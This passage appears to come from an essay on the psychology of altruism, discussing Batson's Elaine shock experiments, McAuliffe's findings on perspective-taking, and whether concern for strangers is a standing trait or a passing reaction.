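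The figures give some reason to suspect this. Among women who were free to leave, 91 per cent helped when Elaine's questionnaire answers were like their own, but only 18 per cent did when her answers were different. If they all had a standing concern for strangers, it was usually too weak to make them take mild shocks for an Elaine who was unlike them. Batson himself writes that abstract or chronic needs are less likely to arouse this kind of altruism, and that it can make people unfairly partial to those they feel for. George's needs after his stroke are chronic, and someone who helped him only in moments of pity might visit in the first week and seldom after that.

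On the other hand, a standing concern may take the form of a readiness to feel for people when one notices their troubles. McAuliffe's finding that people feel less when told to stay objective, and little more when told to imagine another's feelings, would fit such a readiness. It would also fit a tendency to have brief, unconnected bursts of concern, and seeing someone react once is not enough to tell which of the two they have.

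Researchers could learn more by following up with the people who refused. Some of those who left because the shocks were clearly painful may have thought no more about it. Others may have asked the next day how the other student was, or taken an easier chance to help her a month later, as Ruth did when she went back in the evening to look for the purse she had run past.
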